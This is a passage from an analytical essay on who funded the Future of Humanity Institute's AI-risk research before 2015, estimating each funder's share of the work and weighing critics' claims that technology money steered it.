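The evidence on who paid for the conferences is mixed. In 2014 the project that paid Bostrom also paid for FHI's conferences, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced that FutureTech would co-host the one in September 2013. Participants' fees must have covered some of the cost of that conference. The 2012 conferences probably had similar funding. The 2011 conference took place eight months before FutureTech began, so its money must have come from the founding grant, donors or an outside sponsor.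 Müller also coordinated EUCog, a European research network, which could have contributed to the later events.

| Person or event | Years, to the end of 2014 | Funder | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | From 2005; on the book from 2009 | Oxford Martin School: founding grant, then FutureTech | Strong for 2014, fair for earlier years |
| Stuart Armstrong | From September 2011 | FHI's unassigned funds in late 2012; otherwise probably the School, perhaps with some Amlin money | Strong for late 2012, weak otherwise |
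| Daniel Dewey | From 2012 | Alexander Tamas | Strong |
| Anders Sandberg | From January 2006 | FHI's unassigned funds in late 2012; probably Amlin from 2013; otherwise unknown | Strong for late 2012, fair for Amlin |
| Vincent Müller | From 2013; organised a conference in 2012 | The School, through FutureTech, with a second post in Greece | Fair |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | From 2011 | Unknown; Tallinn's gift covered part of his time at Cambridge | None for FHI |
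| Carl Shulman | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| 2011 conference | January 2011 | Unknown | None |
| 2012 conferences | December 2012 | Probably FutureTech and fees | Weak |
| 2013 conference | September 2013 | FutureTech and fees | Fair |

### Reserves and core staff

FHI used its reserves to keep researchers whose grants had run out. If it covered both Armstrong and Sandberg for six months, the cost was about £55,000 at its basic rate. That was just over 1% of its income over the decade, but without that money FHI might have lost two of the six people it later credited with progress on AI.

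Nobody has said where the reserves came from. They probably came mostly from private gifts, because the institutional funders gave money for agreed projects. Some could have been fees or income left over from earlier years.

Some money also supported the AI work indirectly by paying for assistants and administrators. Before the end of 2013, FHI hired a research assistant to help with *Superintelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this had worked well, but in December 2013 FHI couldn't afford to employ one full-time. He did not name the assistant or the funder. The assistant can't be identified from the book's acknowledgements, where Bostrom thanks six people for advice or research help and eleven for help with the manuscript.

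Core staff were hard to fund because academic grants pay for researchers, perhaps a workshop, and as little administration as possible. In 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh was a researcher, staff manager, fundraiser, press officer and conference organiser. Bostrom was also losing a lot of time to administration.

In 2013, industry money allowed FHI to hire a general project manager and an office administrator who was also Bostrom's personal assistant. Amlin is the only company known to have been funding FHI on that scale. By April 2014, FHI's core staff consisted of two managers and one person who split their time between administration and assisting Bostrom. Industry money had therefore made two of these three posts possible.

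Under its agreement with FHI, Amlin paid about £300,000 a year for four posts. At FHI's basic cost of £55,000 per post, these would have cost £220,000, leaving about £80,000 for travel, workshops and support staff. The project manager may have filled one of the four posts.

Amlin matters to the AI work because these staff served everyone. If an assistant handled correspondence that would have taken Bostrom ten hours a week, he would have ten more hours for writing, even though an agreement about insurance models would not mention his book. The book's acknowledgements include some evidence of this kind of help. Bostrom thanks Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed the Amlin project in its early stages, and Cecilia Tilli, a member of its working party, for helping to prepare the manuscript.

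However, the insurance project took time that could have gone to AI. Bostrom directed it, and Armstrong and Sandberg wrote papers for it. In December 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that several researchers were spending quite a bit of their time on less relevant work to satisfy a funder, and that he would have liked to buy out their time. The Amlin agreement was a poor way to support AI research compared with an unrestricted gift of the same size, but much better than having no money for the same people.

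### From one fellowship to nearly everything

The narrowest answer is Tamas's gift for Dewey, the only money from an identified technology investor. In April 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh credited Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Dewey, Shulman and himself with progress on AI risk. Dewey was one of these six people, or 17%, and his fellowship cost between 8% and 11% of that year's budget.

Both percentages probably understate Tamas's contribution, because Dewey seems to have worked on AI full-time and most of the others did not. The result changes if we estimate how much time each person spent on AI from 2011 to 2014, but the shares of time below are guesses.

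| Person | Years at FHI, 2011–14 | Share of time on AI | Researcher-years of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 4 | Half | 2.0 |
| Armstrong | 3.3 | Three-quarters | 2.5 |
| Dewey | 2.5 | All | 2.5 |
| Sandberg | 4 | A quarter | 1.0 |
| Müller | 2 | Half | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 9.0 |

Bostrom was also running two programmes and writing about other existential risks. Armstrong also wrote about insurance and the spread of life between galaxies. Sandberg had the widest interests of the group, and a commenter on *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* thought he worked on existential risk less often than Bostrom and Armstrong did. Müller held a second post in Greece. Shulman and Ó hÉigeartaigh are left out because there is too little evidence about how they spent their time.

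On these guesses, Tamas paid for 28% of the AI work. If Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg had worked only on AI, his share would fall to 17%. If everyone except Dewey had spent half as much time on AI as the table assumes, it would rise to 43%. The estimate is rough, but on any of these assumptions Tamas paid for a larger share of the AI work than of the institute's budget.

Adding other kinds of money raises the share further.

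| Money counted as technology, private or commercial | Researcher-years of AI work | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tamas's gift for Dewey | 2.5 | 28% |
| Plus other private gifts, if they supplied the reserves | 3.0 | 33% |
| Plus Amlin's support through core staff | Up to 3.6 | Up to 40% |
| Plus Armstrong's and Sandberg's time on AI, if Amlin paid their salaries from mid-2013 | Up to 4.8 | Up to 53% |
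| Plus the Oxford Martin School's money | About 9.0 | Nearly 100% |

The second row assumes that the reserves paid Armstrong and Sandberg for six months each. With three-quarters of one man's time and a quarter of the other's spent on AI, that comes to half a researcher-year of AI work. The money was private, but only Tamas's part is known to have come from technology.

For the third row, about half of the nine researcher-years fall between the middle of 2013 and the end of 2014, when Amlin was supporting core staff. Excluding Dewey, whom Tamas has already paid for, leaves three. FHI put the full cost of a researcher-year at £77,000, of which £22,000 went on travel, workshops and a share of management time. If all of that £22,000 had been for core staff, and Amlin had paid for two-thirds of them, it would have covered 19% of the cost of the three years, or about 0.6 researcher-years. The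 true figure must be lower, because some of the £22,000 went on travel and workshops.

The fourth row is less likely, because Armstrong still had a James Martin title in May 2014 and Amlin was paying for research on insurance. But if Amlin's contract covered a researcher's full salary and that researcher spent part of the week on AI, Amlin was also paying for the AI work, possibly without knowing it.

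The share paid for by technology money is much more than half only if it includes the School's money. A university institution awarded that money, so it counts as technology money only if it is traced back to how Martin became rich. If it is counted, nearly all of the AI work would have depended on fortunes made in computing, apart from any time that public grants or Müller's Greek college paid for.

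The same steps give different results for FHI's whole budget in 2013–14. The share is 8% to 11% for Dewey alone, about 13% with all private gifts, 57% with Amlin added, and 100% with the School. Most of the increase from 13% to 57% is money for insurance research, so the budget is a bad measure of support for work on AI.

### Easy mistakes

Tamas paid for one post, that of the "Alexander Tamas Research Fellow" who worked at FutureTech, although the title could suggest that he paid for FutureTech itself. Even if the £225,000 was his, the School gave the programme more than five times as much. FHI paid Armstrong from its reserves for part of 2012, although his title seems to show that Martin's money paid him throughout.

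Adding Amlin's support for core staff to the full salaries of the people those staff served can also count the same work twice and bring the shares to more than 100%. The table avoids this by giving Amlin no credit for supporting Dewey and by subtracting the support for Armstrong and Sandberg before adding their salaries.

A more serious problem is that researcher-years don't measure influence. *Superintelligence* probably did more to spread concern about AI than everything else on FHI's list combined, and the School's money very probably funded Bostrom while he wrote most of it. If the book accounts for half the work's value, and the other half is divided among the other people in proportion to their time, Tamas's share falls to about 18%. Dewey's help with the book would raise that share somewhat, since Bostrom thanks him for discussions, detailed comments and research help.

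The calculation also leaves out work that other organisations paid for. Bostrom discussed his ideas with Yudkowsky, and FHI hosted workshops with Yudkowsky's institute, which had received much of its early money from Peter Thiel. FHI therefore benefited from technology-industry money that never entered its accounts. Nobody can say how many researcher-years this help was worth, and FHI's own researchers must have helped the other institute in return.

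### What would have happened without each gift

FHI began working on AI before it received most of the money that people now associate with that work. Bostrom had been writing for about two years when FutureTech began in September 2011. Armstrong's report on utility indifference, the first AI conference and the survey of its participants also came before FutureTech. Dewey arrived in 2012, Amlin in 2013 and Musk's money in 2015, so none of them can have started the work.

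The private donors of 2008–09 are a possible exception. They supplied about half of FHI's income in the year to September 2009, and Bostrom began his book in 2009. The School probably paid his salary. But without the donors, FHI would have had much less to pay its other staff, and Bostrom might have spent more of that year fundraising.

Without Tamas, FHI would probably have had to choose between Dewey and someone else. In the autumn of 2012 it could afford only one of four strong applicants for a post. Beckstead thought he had been one of the four and Owen Cotton-Barratt might have been another. Neither was mainly an AI researcher at the time, so more money would not necessarily have meant more work on AI.

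*Superintelligence* would almost certainly have appeared without Dewey, though perhaps with more mistakes. It would have been harder to find someone else to do the work his fellowship led to. He helped Russell and Tegmark draft research priorities for AI safety, which the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015, and later helped run the institute's grant competition. Others could have done this work, but in 2014 few people were paid to think about AI risk full-time.

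FHI's small reserves may have made more difference than any other money of that size. Without them, Armstrong might have left at the end of 2012, a little over a year after he arrived. Counting three-quarters of his time as AI work, FHI would then have lost about one and a half researcher-years of it by the end of 2014. FHI's managers also seem to have thought the reserves important. In December 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh ranked rebuilding them first among the uses for new money and hiring more researchers last.

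Amlin's support came too late to affect the writing of *Superintelligence* much. Müller and Bostrom had named the book's title, publisher and year in the invitation to their survey, and they sent the last invitations in about May 2013, the month FHI announced the agreement. The new assistant could have given Bostrom more time for revision, but he would surely have finished the book anyway.

Losing Amlin would have done more damage to the rest of the institute. FHI would have lost about 44% of its 2013–14 budget, including the funding for two of its three core posts. If the agreement was also paying Sandberg, he would have needed another grant within months. FHI was already short of managers. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that it had recently found two very good candidates for project management but could hire only one.

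The School's money would have been the hardest to replace. Bostrom could probably have found another university post, since he had taught at Yale and held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford before FHI existed. He might have written the same book more slowly while teaching. But no other funder is known to have offered to pay for an institute around him in 2005, or for FutureTech in 2011. In April 2014, with the book finished, FHI still had not found a replacement for the School's grant.

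## Whether the funders steered the research

A funder can be irreplaceable without influencing what researchers write. Some critics of the AI industry suspect influence as well as financial dependence. The strongest version of their claim is that technology wealth created the academic concern about AI catastrophe, or gave it a prominence it could not have gained otherwise.

### What the critics claim

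The best-known criticism comes from a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and longtermists hold that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue in the paper that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the movement behind AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

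Gebru and Torres's argument goes beyond the claim that companies paid for the ideas. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls the ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. If that is right, the ideas came first, and money from those companies can't have created them. Torres adds that some believers began to fear extinction as the goal came closer. Sandberg gives this some support when he recalls that FHI at first saw AI mostly as a way to amplify human abilities, although he says the risks soon became prominent.

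The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) that the history of longtermism shows how "money gives immensely damaging ideas a foothold with the public". FHI matters in her account because she thinks Bostrom turned the disreputable transhumanism of Silicon Valley into mainstream analytic philosophy. But she does not identify anyone as a funder of FHI, and her examples of funding concern other organisations. She cites Tallinn's role in founding Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and the latter's money from Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin's gift of $650 million, by far the largest she mentions, dates from 2021.

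Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, calls the whole discussion of AI and existential risk "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". That description has some basis for the Singularity Institute, whose main early donor was Thiel, but it does not fit FHI, since nobody has produced evidence of a gift from him.

Other critics are describing the present. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the AI industry has been able to set the terms of debate, though it also cites Bostrom's 2014 book as an early warning. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the *First Monday* issue, say that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Gebru and Torres's argument and describes today's AI safety researchers as sharing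 "overlapping funding networks". These criticisms could be true of the 2020s and still be weak evidence about the institute, which was funded mainly by Martin's endowment and an insurer's contract.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and treats effective altruism as a strong influence on its course. Sennesh and Hughes, replying to the critics, call the TESCREAL label a conspiracy theory, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on TESCREAL on Kris Yotam's wiki. Even if they are right about the label, rich donors may still have shaped the research.

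*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a more useful reply. It addresses the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and lists the effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, and public debate that concentrates on the future. It then examines whether each effect is happening and, if so, whether talk of extinction caused it. Claims about funding need the same care. A company can profit from an argument that it neither invented nor paid for, so even if AI companies benefit in 2026 from warnings about AI, that is poor evidence of where the warnings came from.

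### Ideas and gifts by date

If technology money created Bostrom's concern about AI, the money should have arrived before the concern did.

| Date | Work on AI | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Bostrom predicts that computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024 | |
| 2001–03 | Bostrom writes about machine intelligence as an existential risk and invents the "paperclip maximiser" | |
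| 2005 | FHI opens and mentions AI once on its first web page | Martin's gift to Oxford |
| 2006–08 | FHI works mainly on human enhancement; AI is one of several dangers at its 2008 conference | European Union grant for enhancement |
| 2009 | Bostrom begins a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter outgrows the rest | Private donors supply about half of FHI's income in the year to September |
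| 2011 | First AI conference in January; Armstrong arrives in September | FutureTech begins in September |
| 2012 | Dewey arrives | Tamas's gift for his fellowship |
| 2013 | Last rounds of the survey of AI experts | Amlin agreement |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears | |
| 2015 | | Grants funded mainly by Musk |

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes powerful enough to turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It kills everyone without hatred, because people are made of material it can use. Bostrom published this example two years before Martin's gift and about twelve years before Musk's money reached FHI, and it already contained much of the argument he later developed in *Superintelligence*. He had been writing about the danger for almost a decade when DeepMind, which Crary herself describes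 as the first company explicitly dedicated to building AGI, was founded in 2010.

The year 2009 is harder to interpret. The unnamed philanthropist who gave more than a third of FHI's budget in 2008–09 may have made a fortune in technology and may have cared about AI. But Bostrom had planned a book on existential risk in general, with a single chapter on AI, which would be an odd way to begin if a donor had wanted a book about AI. Sandberg says the chapter grew because the subject turned out to be deeper than Bostrom expected. He was remembering this fifteen years later, but an early manuscript was circulating in January 2011, which fits his account.

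FHI had other reasons to change direction. According to Sandberg, by 2010 its researchers thought that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI and other catastrophic risks. Ough adds that interest in AI was reviving in the early 2010s after a long slump. But the European grant for enhancement had ended in 2008, and the loss of this public money may have made it easier for FHI to turn to AI, though Sandberg does not say so.

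The dates are weaker evidence against the claim that Bostrom took his ideas from Silicon Valley culture. As a graduate student he joined an email list run by the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. Its members included Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and some people who later helped create cryptocurrencies. Crary is right that hopes and fears about AI circulated there in the 1990s. Bostrom could have picked up ideas on the list without receiving money from anyone on it, so this is evidence about his intellectual background rather than his funding.

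The dates also do not refute Crary's remark about a foothold. A philosopher writing papers on his own has much less influence than an Oxford institute with staff, conferences and a press officer. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that one of FHI's main achievements was to create "legitimacy for and interest in" reducing existential risk. Most of the money for that work came through the Oxford Martin School. Whether technology wealth gave the concern its foothold at Oxford therefore depends largely on whether Martin's fortune counts as technology wealth.

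The journalist Mark O'Connell interviewed Bostrom's circle just over a decade ago and did not believe their argument. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he recalls that AI was then "still basically an abstract notion" with little presence in the culture. Some of the people he found raising the alarm came from the AI field, so the concern was never confined to philosophers. But companies had much less to gain from making their products sound dangerous when few people had heard of them.

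### Freedom under different funders

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, most of FHI's researchers in 2014 could "largely" work on what they thought most important, despite institutional funders' constraints. The two he described as almost entirely free, Bostrom and Dewey, had very different funders. The School, a university institution, was very probably paying Bostrom, and Tamas, a technology investor, was paying Dewey.

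The School asked FHI to look for long-term issues that cut across subjects, while its other institutes worked on more specific problems. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School also pressed researchers to answer the "so what?" question, meaning how their work could change anything. This encouraged FHI to advise governments but did not favour AI over pandemics or nuclear war. In April 2006, FHI described its own agenda as "opportunistic". It would choose questions that it could analyse and that seemed likely to do the most to improve humanity's prospects.

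Dewey's freedom is harder to judge because his full title referred to machine superintelligence and the future of AI. He could work on what he thought most important because Tamas had paid for a post on that subject. If Dewey had decided in 2013 that engineered viruses were a greater danger, he might have had to give up the fellowship. As far as anyone knows, he never wanted to change subject, so it is unclear whether he could have.

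Ó hÉigeartaigh may also have exaggerated Bostrom's freedom, since Bostrom was directing the Amlin project at the time. Sandberg reproduces a photograph of that project's team from January 2014, which shows Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Müller. These four and Dewey did most of the AI work that can be traced to particular people at FHI. The insurance contract therefore involved all of them except Dewey, whose salary came from a technology investor.

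Ough writes that Amlin's funding "obliged" FHI to do this research, though he also heard that Sandberg found it fascinating. This is the clearest case before 2015 of a funder affecting what FHI studied, and the work took time away from AI.

Academic grants also led FHI to do less relevant work, as Bostrom complained in 2011. He was explaining why FHI's research seemed scattered, and added that it would be unfortunate if donors held that work against the institute. The European enhancement project and the Amlin agreement both support his complaint, because in each case FHI promised work on something other than AI in return for a grant.

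However, more private money would not necessarily have gone to AI. When Beckstead asked what FHI would do with another £600,000, Ó hÉigeartaigh's list included freeing existing researchers from their grants and hiring people in synthetic biology, the history of science and technology, and the social study of science. With £3 million, FHI might have made detailed studies of synthetic biology, nuclear war and surveillance. He may have thought that FHI already had enough people working on AI, or that existing researchers would do more of it once freed from their grants.

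This evidence probably means that private money made it easier for FHI's researchers to work on AI when they already wanted to, and that funders did not have to tell them what to conclude. Armstrong's case shows how little money this could take. In late 2012, FHI's unassigned funds kept him employed between grants, and he continued to publish about AI, as he had before he joined.

### Donors who already agreed

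A donor can change which views dominate a field without changing any scholar's mind. Suppose twenty scholars are looking for money to study AI. Ten think it could cause a catastrophe and ten think the danger is exaggerated. A rich donor who fears a catastrophe gives fellowships to the first ten, asks for no particular conclusion, and never contacts them again. They write what they believe. The other ten take teaching jobs and publish little on the subject. A few years later, someone reading the literature would find that nearly every specialist is worried.

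Something like this could have happened around FHI. In the same 2011 discussion, a questioner asked Bostrom how much of an unrestricted gift would fund research that someone with typical Singularity Institute views would consider highly relevant. Bostrom replied "A high fraction," and added that the research he would prefer to do with such money "probably coincides pretty well" with what that person would want. A donor with those views therefore had no reason to attach conditions.

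Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it is hard to get academics to pursue any research agenda but their own. If so, a donor who wants a particular kind of research does better to choose the right person than to give instructions. The same participant noted that FHI could use earmarked money to create posts specifically on machine intelligence. Tamas paid for such a post the following year.

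FHI also made its own choices. It hired researchers on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people but also gave him a great deal of control over who stayed. A donor who shared his priorities could leave these decisions to him. Sandberg similarly says that, in a later period, unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission", left researchers free to expand. They might not have received it if the foundation had thought their work misguided.

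Martin also chose people whose views he liked. He believed that the twenty-first century would be a "make or break century", which Sandberg says suited FHI very well. He spoke up for the institute in Oxford and attended its 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. FHI's staff named their main seminar room after him and kept his picture in the middle of the whiteboard, and they probably sometimes thought about what he would like. But Martin seems to have favoured people who worried about the future in general. He complained that AI had failed, so he is unlikely to have selected FHI's researchers because they feared it would succeed.

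FHI also had contact with people who were building AI or investing in it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at its January 2011 conference, and Ough lists him among the technology leaders who visited the institute by the mid-2010s. Tallinn also visited occasionally. Hassabis is not among FHI's known donors, but researchers who want a company to take their advice have a reason to stay on good terms with its founders. They might prefer to recommend safety research, which the company could do itself, over laws that would stop it from building its product. None of the published accounts shows FHI's researchers softening their advice in this way, though an outsider would find it hard to notice if they had.

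Donors could also have influenced the field cheaply. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a companion paper in *First Monday*, describes four ways in which ideas spread among AI safety researchers: online communities, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. FHI was involved in all four before 2015. In 2006 it helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias, which later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. It also surveyed AI experts, published papers and gave small prizes to students. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the prizes were an effective way to build relationships with promising young researchers. A donor who paid for one could have affected which subject a student entered, and that may matter more in the long run than changing a sentence in a paper.

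Critics might answer that the content of FHI's work suited the technology industry anyway. Prospect argues that enthusiasts and people who predict doom both advertise the technology's "awesome power". The argument has some merit, but it makes influence very hard to disprove, since anyone who takes AI seriously will say it could become powerful. FutureTech's other well-known result was Frey and Osborne's estimate that computers might put 47% of jobs at risk. Sandberg says people often misunderstood that figure, but a company hoping to distract from the ordinary harms of its products would hardly have chosen to fund the research.

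A conflict of interest can be a problem even when nobody acts on it. If a drug company pays for an institute that tests its drugs, the institute has a reason to avoid unfavorable results whether or not the company complains. The problem is worst when the funder has a stake in the result and the researchers can't do without the money. FHI needed the School's money, but the School had no obvious stake in what FHI said about AI. Tamas might have had one as a technology investor, but he paid for only one post. Amlin provided a large share of the budget and had a stake in the insurance research. After 2015 the conflict of interest over AI became more serious, because Musk, a founder of OpenAI, was the main source of a large grant.

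### What would count as evidence of steering

Several kinds of evidence could show that a funder controlled FHI's research on AI.

| Evidence | What it would have to show | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A funder could choose topics, or approve or delay publication | The Amlin and Tamas agreements are not public; each paid for work on a stated subject |
| Changed conclusions | A researcher altered a finding after a funder objected | No known case in the AI work |
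| Dropped topics | FHI gave up or avoided a subject to please a funder | FHI began to wind down its enhancement work around 2010, for what Sandberg describes as research reasons |
| Appointments | A funder chose or rejected a researcher | No account of how Tamas and FHI settled on Dewey |
| Testimony | A researcher or funder describes pressure | Complaints about time spent on less relevant work; none known about conclusions on AI |

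The institutional funders asked FHI not to keep its progress reports online. This was the closest thing to a restriction on publication. It limited what outsiders could learn about the institute but did not stop anyone from publishing a paper.

The most serious finding would be that funders had changed the research's conclusions. Someone who still has the manuscript of *Superintelligence* that circulated in January 2011, before FutureTech, Tamas's fellowship and the Amlin agreement, could compare it with the published book. No such comparison seems to have been published. If the manuscript criticised technology companies and the book left the criticism out, that would suggest a funder's influence, though Bostrom might simply have changed his mind in three years. A letter or an email from a funder would be much stronger evidence.

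Testimony is the most informative evidence available now. Former staff spoke freely to Ough about the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy and Bostrom's weaknesses as a manager. One of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt, showed Ough a critical resignation letter. People this candid would probably have mentioned it if a donor had told them what to say about AI, though some may have depended on the same donors in later jobs.

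In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes promoting longtermism for roughly a decade before 2019 and giving talks at FHI. Torres has since become one of the movement's harshest critics and would have good reason to publicise any interference by donors. But a visiting speaker would not normally see a grant agreement or hear what a donor said to the director in private.
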